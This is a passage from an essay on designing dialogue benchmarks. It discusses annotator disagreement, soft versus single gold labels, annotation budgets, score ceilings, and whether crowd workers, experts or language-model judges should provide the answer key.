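| Gemma 3, 27 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
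| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to do best where people agree but often fall behind medium-sized ones where people disagree. The table only partly supports this. The medium-sized Gemma model clearly beat the largest one on intolerance and entertainment, but it also matched the largest one on the agreed questions, so their order hardly changed. The largest Qwen model was the best of its family on two of the three disputed questions. The medium-sized Qwen model showed the clearest reversal, as it was the worst of its family on both agreed questions and the best on intolerance.

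Even that reversal is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed both the question and the scoring rule. The medium-sized model may just be better at recognizing intolerance than at recognizing Saxony. Scoring the intolerance question by F1 as well would have helped separate the effects of the two changes.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) scored the same models on the same items against both kinds of key. The items came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each pair of sentences. Kohli trained one version of a small language model on the majority labels and another on the full spread of answers, then tested both on 467 new pairs. Their accuracy against the majority label was almost identical, at 76.9% and 77.8%. They differed in *calibration*, or how well a model's confidence matches the facts.

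| Calibration error (lower is better) | Trained on majority labels | Trained on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against the majority label | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Measured against the annotators' shares | 0.090 | 0.031 |

Each model looks nearly three times as good as the other under the key that resembles its own training data. This is because a key with one gold label assigns its answer a probability of 100%. If 62% of annotators think one sentence follows from the other, and a model gives that answer a probability of 62%, the model matches the annotators exactly but is scored as underconfident under that key.

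*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for emotions in recorded speech. The study compared models trained on the winning label with models trained on listeners' full votes. Their average recall was nearly the same when scored against the winning label (0.731 and 0.736). When the models were scored against the full votes, training on those votes reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence (cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value) from 1.223 to 0.510.

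In both studies, the choice of answer key had little effect on which model chose the popular answer more often, but a large effect on which model estimated people's answers better. The models in each comparison differed mainly in their training labels, which made this contrast easier to find. The choice of key might matter less when comparing chatbots from different companies, because they differ in many other ways.

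### How often a small crowd picks the less popular reply

Real benchmarks rarely have 100 answers per item, and a small sample can misrepresent the population. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators prefer one of two replies. If a designer asks five at random, the majority will prefer the other reply about 32% of the time. With 25 annotators, this still happens about 15% of the time.

A soft label also varies from sample to sample. If a share *p* of the population would choose an answer and *K* people respond, the *standard error*, the typical distance between the sample's share and the true one, is

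standard error = √(p(1 − p) / K)

The last column of the table below shows the average total variation for a system that predicts the true 60–40 split exactly. Its score is above 0 because the stored shares differ slightly from the true split.

| Annotators per item | Majority picks the less popular reply | Standard error of the 60% share | Total variation for a perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|
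| 1 | 40% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 15% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The ten workers' answers to the dinner item are therefore weak evidence of what people in general would want. The true share of people who would leave the user off could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

These errors matter less for a whole benchmark than for one item. Suppose a benchmark has 100 two-option items with a 60–40 split, each labeled by five annotators. A system that always gives the more popular reply scores about 68, and one that always gives the less popular reply scores about 32. With perfect labels, they would score 100 and 0. The errors shrink the gap by almost two-thirds, but the better system will still nearly always be ahead. If the true gap were small, the same errors could easily reverse the order.

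### More items or more annotators

With a fixed budget, collecting more annotations per item (*K*) means using fewer items (*N*), since the total number of annotations is N × K. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that labeling more items once each is the best way to find which of two binary classifiers (systems that choose between two labels) is more accurate. This is surprising because a majority vote of five people is more reliable than one person's answer.

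For example, say the items again have two options with a 60–40 split, and two systems always give opposite replies. The better system gives the more popular reply on 60% of items and the worse system does so on 40%, so the true gap is 20 points. The designer can collect 500 annotations.

- With one annotator for each of 500 items, the expected gap is only 4 points. Its standard error is about 4.5 points, and the better system comes out ahead about 81% of the time.
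- With five annotators for each of 100 items, the expected gap is 7.3 points. The standard error rises to about 10 points, and the better system comes out ahead about 77% of the time.

Voting improves each label, but not enough to make up for having a fifth as many items. That argument depends on what the designer wants to measure, though. A designer who wants to know which items people disagree on has to collect more than one answer per item, however many items there are.

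Researchers at Rochester Institute of Technology and Google have studied the trade-off for several scoring rules. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran simulations, because collecting enough real answers to try every combination would have been too expensive. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Fit a statistical model to the answers in a real dataset, then use it to generate answers from as many imaginary annotators as needed.
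2. Create a strong system whose answers have the same spread as people's, and a weaker one that is a slightly distorted copy.
3. Score both against the imaginary annotators' answers, with N items and K answers per item from the annotators and from each system.
4. Mix the two systems' answers at random and score them again, many times. If random mixing produces a gap as large as the real one less than 5% of the time, the benchmark has reliably told the systems apart.

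The team tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 annotations on datasets that included the DICES chatbot safety conversations, social media comments, and tweets about jobs. The table shows the smallest budget that worked for each dataset and the best number of annotators per item at that budget.

| Dataset (answer options) | Accuracy against the most common answer: budget, annotators per item | Total variation: budget, annotators per item |
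|---|---|---|
| DICES (3) | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 |
| Toxic comments (2) | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 |
| Offensive posts in 21 countries (2) | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 (5) | 250, 1 | 250, 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 (12) | 500, 100 | 250, 240 |

For accuracy, one or two annotators per item usually worked best, which fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem. The simulated systems also answer each item K times. As K grows, the weaker system's most common answer is increasingly likely to be right despite its errors, so it catches up with the stronger system. Total variation benefits from a larger K because it uses all the answers. In their Google Research summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that designers often need more than ten. They add that about 1,000 annotations in total can be enough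 if the split between items and raters suits the scoring rule.

Designers shouldn't copy the values in the table directly. A budget of 500 with 80 annotators per item covers only six conversations, and 250 with 240 annotators covers a single tweet. These small samples are enough in the simulation because the weaker system is a distorted copy of the stronger one. Real chatbots fail on different topics, and a benchmark of six conversations would miss most of those topics. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other patterns of error or check the results by collecting new data.

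The simulation also assumes that the ideal system reproduces the spread of human answers, as System Y does and System X does not. The simulation can help a designer who has already chosen a soft label decide how many annotators to hire, but it is not a reason to choose a soft label.

The figure of 1,000 annotations also assumes a fairly large difference between the systems. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier simulation of rating scales, which mostly compared systems that were closer together. With 1,000 items, the simulation needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to separate the systems by *mean absolute error*, the average distance between a system's mean rating and people's. Most test sets contain far fewer ratings. When the simulation instead counted the items on which each system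 came closer to people's average rating, adding items helped more than adding raters.

Both simulations treated every answer as coming from a new person. But the same people usually rate many items, and someone strict about one conversation is probably strict about the next, so their errors don't cancel out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by resampling real annotators together with all of their answers. On DICES, this raised the best number of answers per item for mean absolute error from 40 to 100. On the toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the number of annotations needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

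The DICES results also show that costs rise quickly as systems become more alike. The weaker system in this study was a copy of the stronger one with some answers changed at random.

| Scoring rule on DICES | Budget when 30% of answers change | Budget when 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common answer | 5,000 | more than 50,000 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1,000 | 2,500 |

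The best number of annotators for accuracy at the 5,000 budget was 40, whereas the 2025 study had recommended one annotator for the same dataset. Tracking annotators doesn't explain the change, because the best number was still 40 when the new simulation didn't track who gave each answer. The results probably differ because the new study drew on real answers instead of a fitted statistical model. The general advice to match the number of annotators to the scoring rule seems sound, but the exact numbers depend heavily on the simulation.

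Kohli's experiments give a rough guide to how many annotators soft labels need. Models trained on the answers of 10 annotators per item achieved 87% to 95% of the improvement in Kullback–Leibler divergence that came from using all 100. Models needed 20 to 50 annotators per item to learn which items people dispute. The training data had three answer options, and Kohli expects the numbers to differ elsewhere.

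### The highest score a system can expect

A key with one answer per item also limits how well a system can score on disputed items. Even a system that predicts exactly how the population divides can't reliably predict which answer a particular group of five annotators favored. On items with a 60–40 split, it would at best match the stored label 68% of the time on average. A designer who doesn't know this limit may think a system that has reached it can still improve a lot.

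*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) introduced a way to estimate the limit from the answers. The first part of its dataset, Anecdotes, contains 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and commenters vote on who was in the wrong. Half of the stories have eight votes or fewer. The second part, Dilemmas, contains 10,000 pairs of actions, such as telling a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical action.

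The method imagines a system that knows how the whole community would divide on every item, and estimates its score in four steps:

1. Use the votes on all items to estimate how common lopsided and even splits are.
2. For each item, combine that general pattern with the item's own votes to get a range of plausible splits in the community.
3. Draw one split from each range, predict its most popular answer, and score the predictions against the stored labels.
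4. Repeat thousands of times and average the scores.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every possible split of opinion in the community was equally likely before the vote. If five people voted three to two, the stored label matches the community's most popular answer with a probability of about 66%. The probability rises to 89% for a four-to-one vote and 98% for a unanimous vote. Even a system with perfect knowledge of the community would therefore be expected to score no more than about 66% on a benchmark made up entirely of three-to-two votes.

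| Macro-F1 on the test items | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 0.707 | 0.846 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Best model of 2020 | 0.305 | 0.783 |

The best model on Dilemmas seemed to be 22 points short of a perfect score, but it was only about 6 points below the limit. On Anecdotes, the best model was 40 points below the limit, so disagreement between people doesn't explain its poor performance. These models are long out of date, but the limits would be the same for a current system because they depend on the votes. People also scored far below the limit on Anecdotes, which makes "human-level" a poor target where opinions differ. A dialogue benchmark's designer could calculate a similar limit from existing votes.

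Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and found that its estimate of macro-F1 was off by 0.6% for data like Anecdotes and by 3.1% when each item had only three votes. But the method assumes that people vote independently. Reddit users could read other comments before voting, and if those comments swayed them toward the majority, the votes would look more lopsided than people's real opinions and the limit would be too high. Careless votes lower the limit, because the method treats them as part of the community's opinion. A low limit may therefore reflect bad annotation, so designers should check the labels before using it to excuse a system's errors.

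A limit doesn't change the order of systems by itself, but it leaves less room between their scores, which makes a close ranking harder to trust. As with wrong labels, a score well above the limit suggests that a system has learned the quirks of the answer key.

### When disagreement can change the ranking

A designer can safely ignore disagreement if the disputed items are too few to change the systems' ranking. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are disputed, and one system gets 95 more of the other items right than its rival. Even under an answer key that gave the rival full marks on every disputed item and the leader none, the leader would still be 45 items ahead.

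This test is harder to pass in dialogue. Even with Circa's relaxed labels, at least one of the five workers disagreed on 29% of exchanges, or nearly 10,000 items, and the scores of two good systems are unlikely to differ by that much. Some of the dissenting answers were surely mistakes, but people can also disagree about items that all five workers labeled the same way. If annotators in general split 60–40 on an item, five chosen at random will still all agree about 9% of the time.

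Disagreement is also less of a concern when a designer only wants to know which system gives the most popular answer more often, and the label errors don't favor either system. In that case, it is enough to have many items with few annotators each. Ignoring disagreement is unsafe when systems are nearly tied, when the benchmark measures confidence, or when systems behave differently on disputed items. For example, an assistant that acts on hints and one that asks again might be equally good on clear requests, so their ranking would depend on the answer key for the unclear ones. Even a system with a large lead in the average score can serve a group of users badly.

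None of these studies compared current chatbots under several keys on the same dialogue items. A designer could take 500 exchanges from a benchmark such as Circa, including some with unanimous labels, and ask 50 people per exchange to pick their preferred next step and tick every other step they consider acceptable. The designer would then rank about ten current systems under a gold label, a set of acceptable responses, a soft label and a separate key for each group of annotators.

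Rankings would differ a little between keys by chance alone. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, studies human ratings of machine translation and treats a stable ranking across repeated evaluations as essential. To apply the same idea here, the designer could split the annotators into two random halves, build every type of key from each half, and compare the two rankings that each type produces. If switching to another type of key changes the ranking no more than switching halves does, the simplest key is good enough. If it changes the ranking much more, the designer still has to determine which ranking is right, for instance by having new users talk to the systems and seeing which key best predicts their preferences.

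Collecting 25,000 answers would take about 160 hours and cost about $2,100 before platform fees. This assumes that each answer takes 23 seconds, as in Circa, and that workers earn $13 an hour, roughly what the freelancers who labeled the expert explanations earned. Ticking every acceptable option would take longer. Collecting 50 answers for every exchange in Circa would take about 11,000 hours and cost about $142,000, so it makes sense to run the comparison on a sample first.

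## Crowd workers, experts and language models as sources of the answer

Asking more crowd workers measures their opinions more precisely, but that is little use if they are the wrong people to ask. A benchmark designer can instead take the expected response from experts, professional writers or a language model. Each is a good source for some kinds of item, and their answers often conflict.

### What experts notice

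The argument for using experts is that they notice things untrained people miss. Some of the best evidence for this comes from conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models answered 21 questions about 200 such conversations, including whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

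In one set of conversations, experts judged some of the supporters dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. For example, one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts thought this was dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, one thought the remark validated emotions, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it encouraged the person to say more.

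The 48% figure counts every conversation in which at least one worker differed from the experts, so individual workers differed less often than it suggests. A typical conversation in this set had three crowd workers. If they answered independently, about one in five took a dismissive reply as supportive. Voting would not have solved the problem, though. Kumar and colleagues found that the crowd's average answer still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

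The table shows agreement as weighted kappa. The model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Question | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supporter encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did the supporter give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Did the supporter show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Did the supporter dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
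| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but 0.33 matches its detailed results. The model did not outperform an expert, even though 0.60 is higher than 0.58. The researchers compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. The crowd had the same advantage and still did much worse. A designer who relied on the median would miss that the model was barely better than the crowd on dismissiveness, where the crowd's mistakes could do the most harm.

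Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the workers gave supporters credit for good intentions. An hour of training did not remove the gap. On one set of conversations, trained freelancers' agreement with the experts on whether the supporter had explored the person's feelings was 0.51, compared with a median of 0.76 among the experts themselves.

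The people who had asked for support sometimes rated the replies too. On six of the nine questions in one dataset, the crowd agreed with them more closely than the experts did (median kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have rated generously, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. Even so, the people in the conversation have a stronger claim to decide the answer than an expert applying a theory if a benchmark is meant to measure whether people feel understood, though not if it measures whether a supporter follows good practice.

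### How much physicians agree

The case for experts is easier to make in medicine, because a reply that sounds fine to a patient may be dangerous. HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria that serve as the answer key in place of reference responses, and a system earns credit for each criterion its reply meets. Two differently worded replies can therefore both score well, which fits the view that several responses are acceptable.

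Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, analyzes 29,511 of these decisions from 3,671 conversations, with two to five physicians on each decision. It scores each physician against the others who judged the same reply, using macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met." Random guesses in the right proportions would score 0.5, and perfect agreement would score 1. The physicians scored 0.672, and Gemma-4-31B, a language model from Google, scored 0.698 against the same physicians.

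The model therefore matched a typical physician slightly better than another physician did. That is a good reason to let it apply the criteria, but it doesn't show that the model could have written them. Scores also depend on which model does the grading, so two laboratories that use the same physicians' criteria but different graders can't compare their scores directly. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest part when graded by Gemma than when OpenAI graded it with GPT-4.1.

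HealthBench's physicians are a better source of answers than the public, but they don't all apply the same standard. A benchmark designer who hires one physician per item would record that physician's standard as if the whole profession shared it.

### When experts and the crowd disagree about safety

Kumar and colleagues treat experts as the benchmark and disagreement with them as unreliability. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) argue in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* that crowd workers and experts know different things. They studied the smaller DICES set, which has 350 chatbot conversations labeled by both crowd workers and trust-and-safety specialists, who write safety guidelines and oversee safety evaluations.

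| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

Crowd workers and experts disagreed on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the crowd was more lenient. The crowd majority passed 60% of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

Some of these disagreements come from rules that crowd workers had no reason to know. In one conversation, a user celebrates the Fourth of July by setting off fireworks, and the chatbot says, "Have a blast." The experts labeled this unsafe because it involves regulated goods, although fireworks are legal in some US states. Agreement between the crowd and the experts, on a kappa-like scale, was lowest for company policy (0.13) and higher for harmful content (0.31) and political affiliation (0.40). Wang and colleagues conclude that the experts know the institution's policies,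 while crowd workers know from experience what hurts people like them.

This explanation works well for policy but less well for bias. The experts cited bias over inherited characteristics about twice as often as the crowd, and bias over gender or sexuality about four times as often. If experience makes crowd workers better at recognizing harm, we would expect them to have found more bias. Perhaps the workers targeted by a remark did notice it but were outnumbered, which a pooled answer can hide, as with the remark about the lynching tree. But many workers may also have overlooked biased replies, or judged the chatbot leniently when the user had made the offensive remark.

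The experts' labels are hard to evaluate too. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, say that one specialist labeled each conversation and five others then verified the label. People are more likely to accept an answer they are checking than to produce it themselves, so nobody knows how often six specialists working separately would have agreed. The experts may look more unified than they are because the data show only the crowd's disagreements.

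Wang and colleagues recommend building an answer key by having specialists decide whether a reply breaks a current policy and a varied crowd judge more general questions of safety. This seems right, and it also lets the designer replace the specialists' labels when the policy changes without asking the crowd again.

### Professional writers

Professional writers may know no more than anyone else about printers or cars, but they can write a conversation that sounds natural from beginning to end. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a benchmark from the freelancing company Upwork. Professional writers wrote whole conversations between a user and an assistant about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone, canceling a subscription or following a recipe, and other professionals then checked each conversation.

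The dataset's description gives 800 conversations with 9,203 turns. (The abstract gives more than 30,000 turns, but 30,715 is the number of replies that annotators judged.) Each language model saw a conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next turn. Five annotators then compared the model's turn with the writer's, without being told which was which. They rated three things:

- whether the two turns had the same content, on a five-point scale
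- whether they had the same style, on a three-point scale
- whether the model's turn was a reasonable continuation, yes or no

Subasic and colleagues tried finer scales for reasonableness in a pilot study but found that people struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. The researchers also included randomly chosen turns and paraphrases of the writer's turn. Annotators rated the random turns lowest and the paraphrases highest, so they were evidently paying attention.

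Even so, all five annotators agreed on only about 25% of items, and the average kappa was 0.33. The researchers then asked an LLM judge to rate the same turns and measured how well its ratings matched the annotators' most common score.

| Annotators who chose the most common score | Judge using a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four | 0.38 | 0.80 |
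| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The judge did best where people agreed. Subasic and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement marks difficult items, which is probably true. But the comparison also becomes less fair as agreement falls. If only two of five people chose a score, another five might prefer a different one, so the judge's "mistake" may be the score most people would choose. Some of the unanimous items are also very easy, because annotators agreed most about the random turns and the reworded copies.

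The main weakness of using a writer's turn as the expected response is that it is only one possible reply. In one conversation about buying a car, the writer's assistant mentions the Ford F-150 truck and asks whether the user has driven one. A model asked what the user needs the truck for, how many people it must seat, what the budget is and several other questions. One annotator gave the model's reply the lowest rating on all three scales. The list is too long for a casual chat, but a good salesperson would ask some of those questions.

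Subasic and colleagues argue that their conversations allow fewer good replies than open-ended chat. To test this, they had GPT-4o answer the same prompt twice and judge whether the answers had similar content. The answers matched 93% of the time on UPHELD and 74% on open-ended questions. This is weak support, because one model giving similar answers twice is little evidence that two people would write the same thing.

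The researchers also trained a version of Llama 3.1 on some of the writers' conversations. Its ratings for similarity to the writers' replies in content and style were about 40% higher than those of older models without this training, but ratings for reasonableness hardly differed between models. This suggests that the training taught the model to write more like Upwork's writers, with no clear sign that its replies made more sense. Greater similarity is valuable to a company that wants its assistant to sound like those writers. Others should give more weight to reasonableness, which doesn't require a system to say what the writer said.

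### Testing whether a model can stand in for a person

Language models are much cheaper than crowd workers or experts, and fatigue doesn't affect their work. Researchers already use them to label data, often after checking only that their labels match the majority label a fair amount of the time. There is no obvious threshold for this agreement, because individual people don't always match the majority either.

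Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with individual people instead. At least three annotators and the model label the same 50 to 100 items, and the test then proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside one annotator. On each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as the person set aside.
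2. Count the items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and those on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's total, because people cost more. The researchers used 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the model's total is higher than the person's reduced total by more than chance would explain. If so, the model beats that person.
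5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model would leave the user off on the dinner item. The model does better than a worker who would ask again, because six of the other nine workers agree with the model and only two agree with that worker. It ties with a worker who would also leave the user off, because five of the other nine agree with both.

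The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 items, the model does at least as well as one annotator on 82, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 88. If the annotator is a crowd worker, the 6-point gap is within the 10-point allowance, but not by enough to rule out chance, so the model fails to beat that person. If the annotator is an expert, the allowance is 20 points and the model wins with the same answers. The larger allowance makes sense as a decision about costs, since experts are expensive, but it means that passing the test against experts doesn't show that a model is as good as an expert.

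Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Given the right prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to judging chatbots, in which experts compare two chatbots' conversations with a user. On another dataset, about how well chatbots support queer youth, two models passed overall, but every model failed on four of the ten questions when the researchers examined them separately. These were often questions that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

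Calderon and colleagues prove that, for items with a fixed list of options, the ideal model under this test always gives the annotators' majority answer. By that standard, System X is a perfect substitute for the ten workers, even though it never asks again. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that takes minority opinions into account.

### A test for larger crowds

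The original test requires the same people to label every item, which crowd workers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, offer a version that doesn't need to know who gave which answer. A computer draws a random sample of items and picks three human answers for each. It then makes a copy in which the model's answer replaces one of the three, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the two sets. It does this hundreds of times. The model passes if agreement in the mixed set stays within an allowance of the human agreement in at least 95% of the samples. The allowance is

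largest acceptable loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

When a model replaces one of the annotators, alpha is allowed to fall by only 0.01 if it was 0.90 among people, but by 0.08 if it was 0.20. A model therefore has to be more precise on questions that people find clear.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), though choosing a prompt after seeing the results gives a model several chances to pass. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The task mattered more than the model, as every model passed on opinions about restaurants and none passed on judgments of persuasiveness.

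One image dataset had independently known answers, so the researchers could check whether the test's results were correct. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when answers are simply right or wrong.

The test is harder to interpret for contested questions. In most cases where the model passed, it raised agreement above the human level. A designer who wants a gold label would welcome this, but one who wants a soft label loses the variation they meant to record. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, which a model fails if it makes the answers too uniform. They also recommend against using the test when alpha among the human annotators is below 0.2, because a model answering at random can start to pass once alpha falls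 below 0.1.

A model can also pass the test with all annotators pooled but fail it within a subgroup. On the DICES conversations, four models passed the pooled test. When the researchers repeated it within each of 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender or race, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the annotators. Unlike response sets, the tests also don't record whether people would have accepted an option they didn't choose.

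### Whether models disagree where people do

Even if language models can't always replace people, they might predict which items people will dispute. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on yes/no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, all doctoral students, each labeled 100 texts per study without discussing them, and 13 language models labeled the same texts.

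In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the weakest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' average alpha was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the researchers. In the first seven studies, two randomly chosen models gave different answers about 8% of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25% of the time when they split.

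Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with one researcher at a time to see whether the models made errors of their own. In the more reliable studies, the models matched that researcher on 89% of texts when the other two researchers agreed, and on 66% when they disagreed. There were only two possible answers, so when the other two disagreed, the researcher being compared was always in the majority. The models therefore sided with the majority in about two-thirds of split decisions, which is better than chance but weak grounds for calling the minority answer wrong.

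After one study's team wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved. Much of the original disagreement came from the instructions, as Röttger and colleagues also found with hate speech.

The team also paid 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts each. The workers disagreed more on the same difficult texts, but they agreed with the researchers much less than the models did. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because doctoral students and recent models are both good at applying a long set of written rules. It is weaker evidence of who would better understand a friend's hint.

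Knowing which items are disputed is also easier than knowing how people divide on them. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models to name the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments. Each model answered 40 times per comment, and the spread of its answers was compared with that of three to five human annotators. The two correlated only weakly (0.20 to 0.24). RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model trained on labels for this kind of comment, reached 0.47.

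The models did best on emotions that people usually name outright. For gratitude, the correlation between how often people and a model chose the label was 0.59 to 0.76. For approval it was only 0.10 to 0.15, presumably because people express approval in many ways without using the word. Dialogue depends heavily on such indirect meanings. For example, people can refuse without using a word for refusal by saying "I have an early start tomorrow."

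Statistical corrections reduced the gap between the spread of the models' answers and that of people's answers by up to 14%, but it was still far larger than RoBERTa's. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, since three to five people give only a rough estimate of how everyone's answers would vary. The four models were also small or inexpensive, so larger models may do better.

The two studies are compatible because Nakamura and colleagues compared different models, whereas Inoshita and colleagues mostly measured how much a single model's answers varied when it was asked again. Disagreement among several models can indicate that an item needs more human answers, but forty answers from one model are a poor substitute for those human answers.

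### Crowd workers who ask a model

The choice between people and models is less clear if the people use models themselves. In 2023, an estimated 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did. The rate on today's platforms may be different, but a rate that high could badly distort an answer key.

If 40% of the workers who answer the dinner item give it to the same language model, and the other workers' answers still split 60%, 30% and 10%, the result depends on the model's answer.

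| | Leave the user off | Ask again | Add the user | Two workers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 40% use a model that says "leave off" | 76% | 18% | 6% | 61% |
| 40% use a model that says "ask again" | 36% | 58% | 6% | 47% |

In the second row, the minority view has shrunk by two-fifths, though the data look better than before because the gold label is still right and agreement has risen. In the third row, the gold label has changed, which can't be detected from the level of agreement. In both cases, a benchmark that compares systems with people would partly compare them with another system.

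Written replies would probably also lose variety if workers hired to think of different ones all asked a language model. In Subasic and colleagues' test, GPT-4o rated its two answers to an open-ended question as similar in content 74% of the time.

Nakamura and colleagues tried to prevent workers from using language models by disabling copy and paste and running several checks for bots and poor-quality data. These measures make using a model less convenient, but a worker can still retype a short exchange or photograph the screen. The usual quality checks don't help much either. A model will normally pass an attention check with an obvious answer, and it can write a plausible reason for any label. Screening workers by their agreement with others may even favor those who use a model, because their answers match one another.

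A better check would be to have a small group answer some of the same items under supervision, in person or on a video call. If the online workers' answers are much more uniform than the supervised group's, the designer has reason to suspect that many of the online answers came from a model. Supervision may make people more careful, so the comparison would work best on items on which careful people disagree.

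### Choosing a source

Ordinary speakers remain the best source of answers for everyday conversation, but designers should ask the participants themselves where possible. A user who responded to a question about dinner by mentioning an early start knows whether they wanted dinner, while other people have to guess. Those guesses still matter if the benchmark is meant to test what a listener could reasonably infer.

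Benchmarks of specialist advice need specialists, because a crowd can easily prefer a pleasant reply that is wrong. HealthBench has physicians write criteria, which seems better than having one physician write the ideal reply. Physicians disagree often enough that several should judge each item, and the designer should keep their separate answers. Patients can still judge whether they understood the advice.

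Contested values are the hardest case, since expertise in a policy doesn't give anyone the right to decide what other people should find offensive. The people responsible for a company's rules should judge whether a reply breaks them. But to find out whether a reply is acceptable to the public, the designer needs a varied group of people, with enough from the groups most affected to see whether they answer differently. The results on DICES show that a language model is a particularly risky substitute for such a group, even if it passes a test on the pooled answers.

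Models are most useful after people have answered. A designer could collect human answers to about 100 items, test a model against them on each question separately, and use it to label the remaining items only for the questions on which it passes. Several different models could also label everything in advance, so that the designer can spend more of the budget for human answers on items where the models disagree. Some of that budget should still go to items where they agree, because the models may all have learned the same misreading.

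## What benchmarks report about annotators and their disagreement

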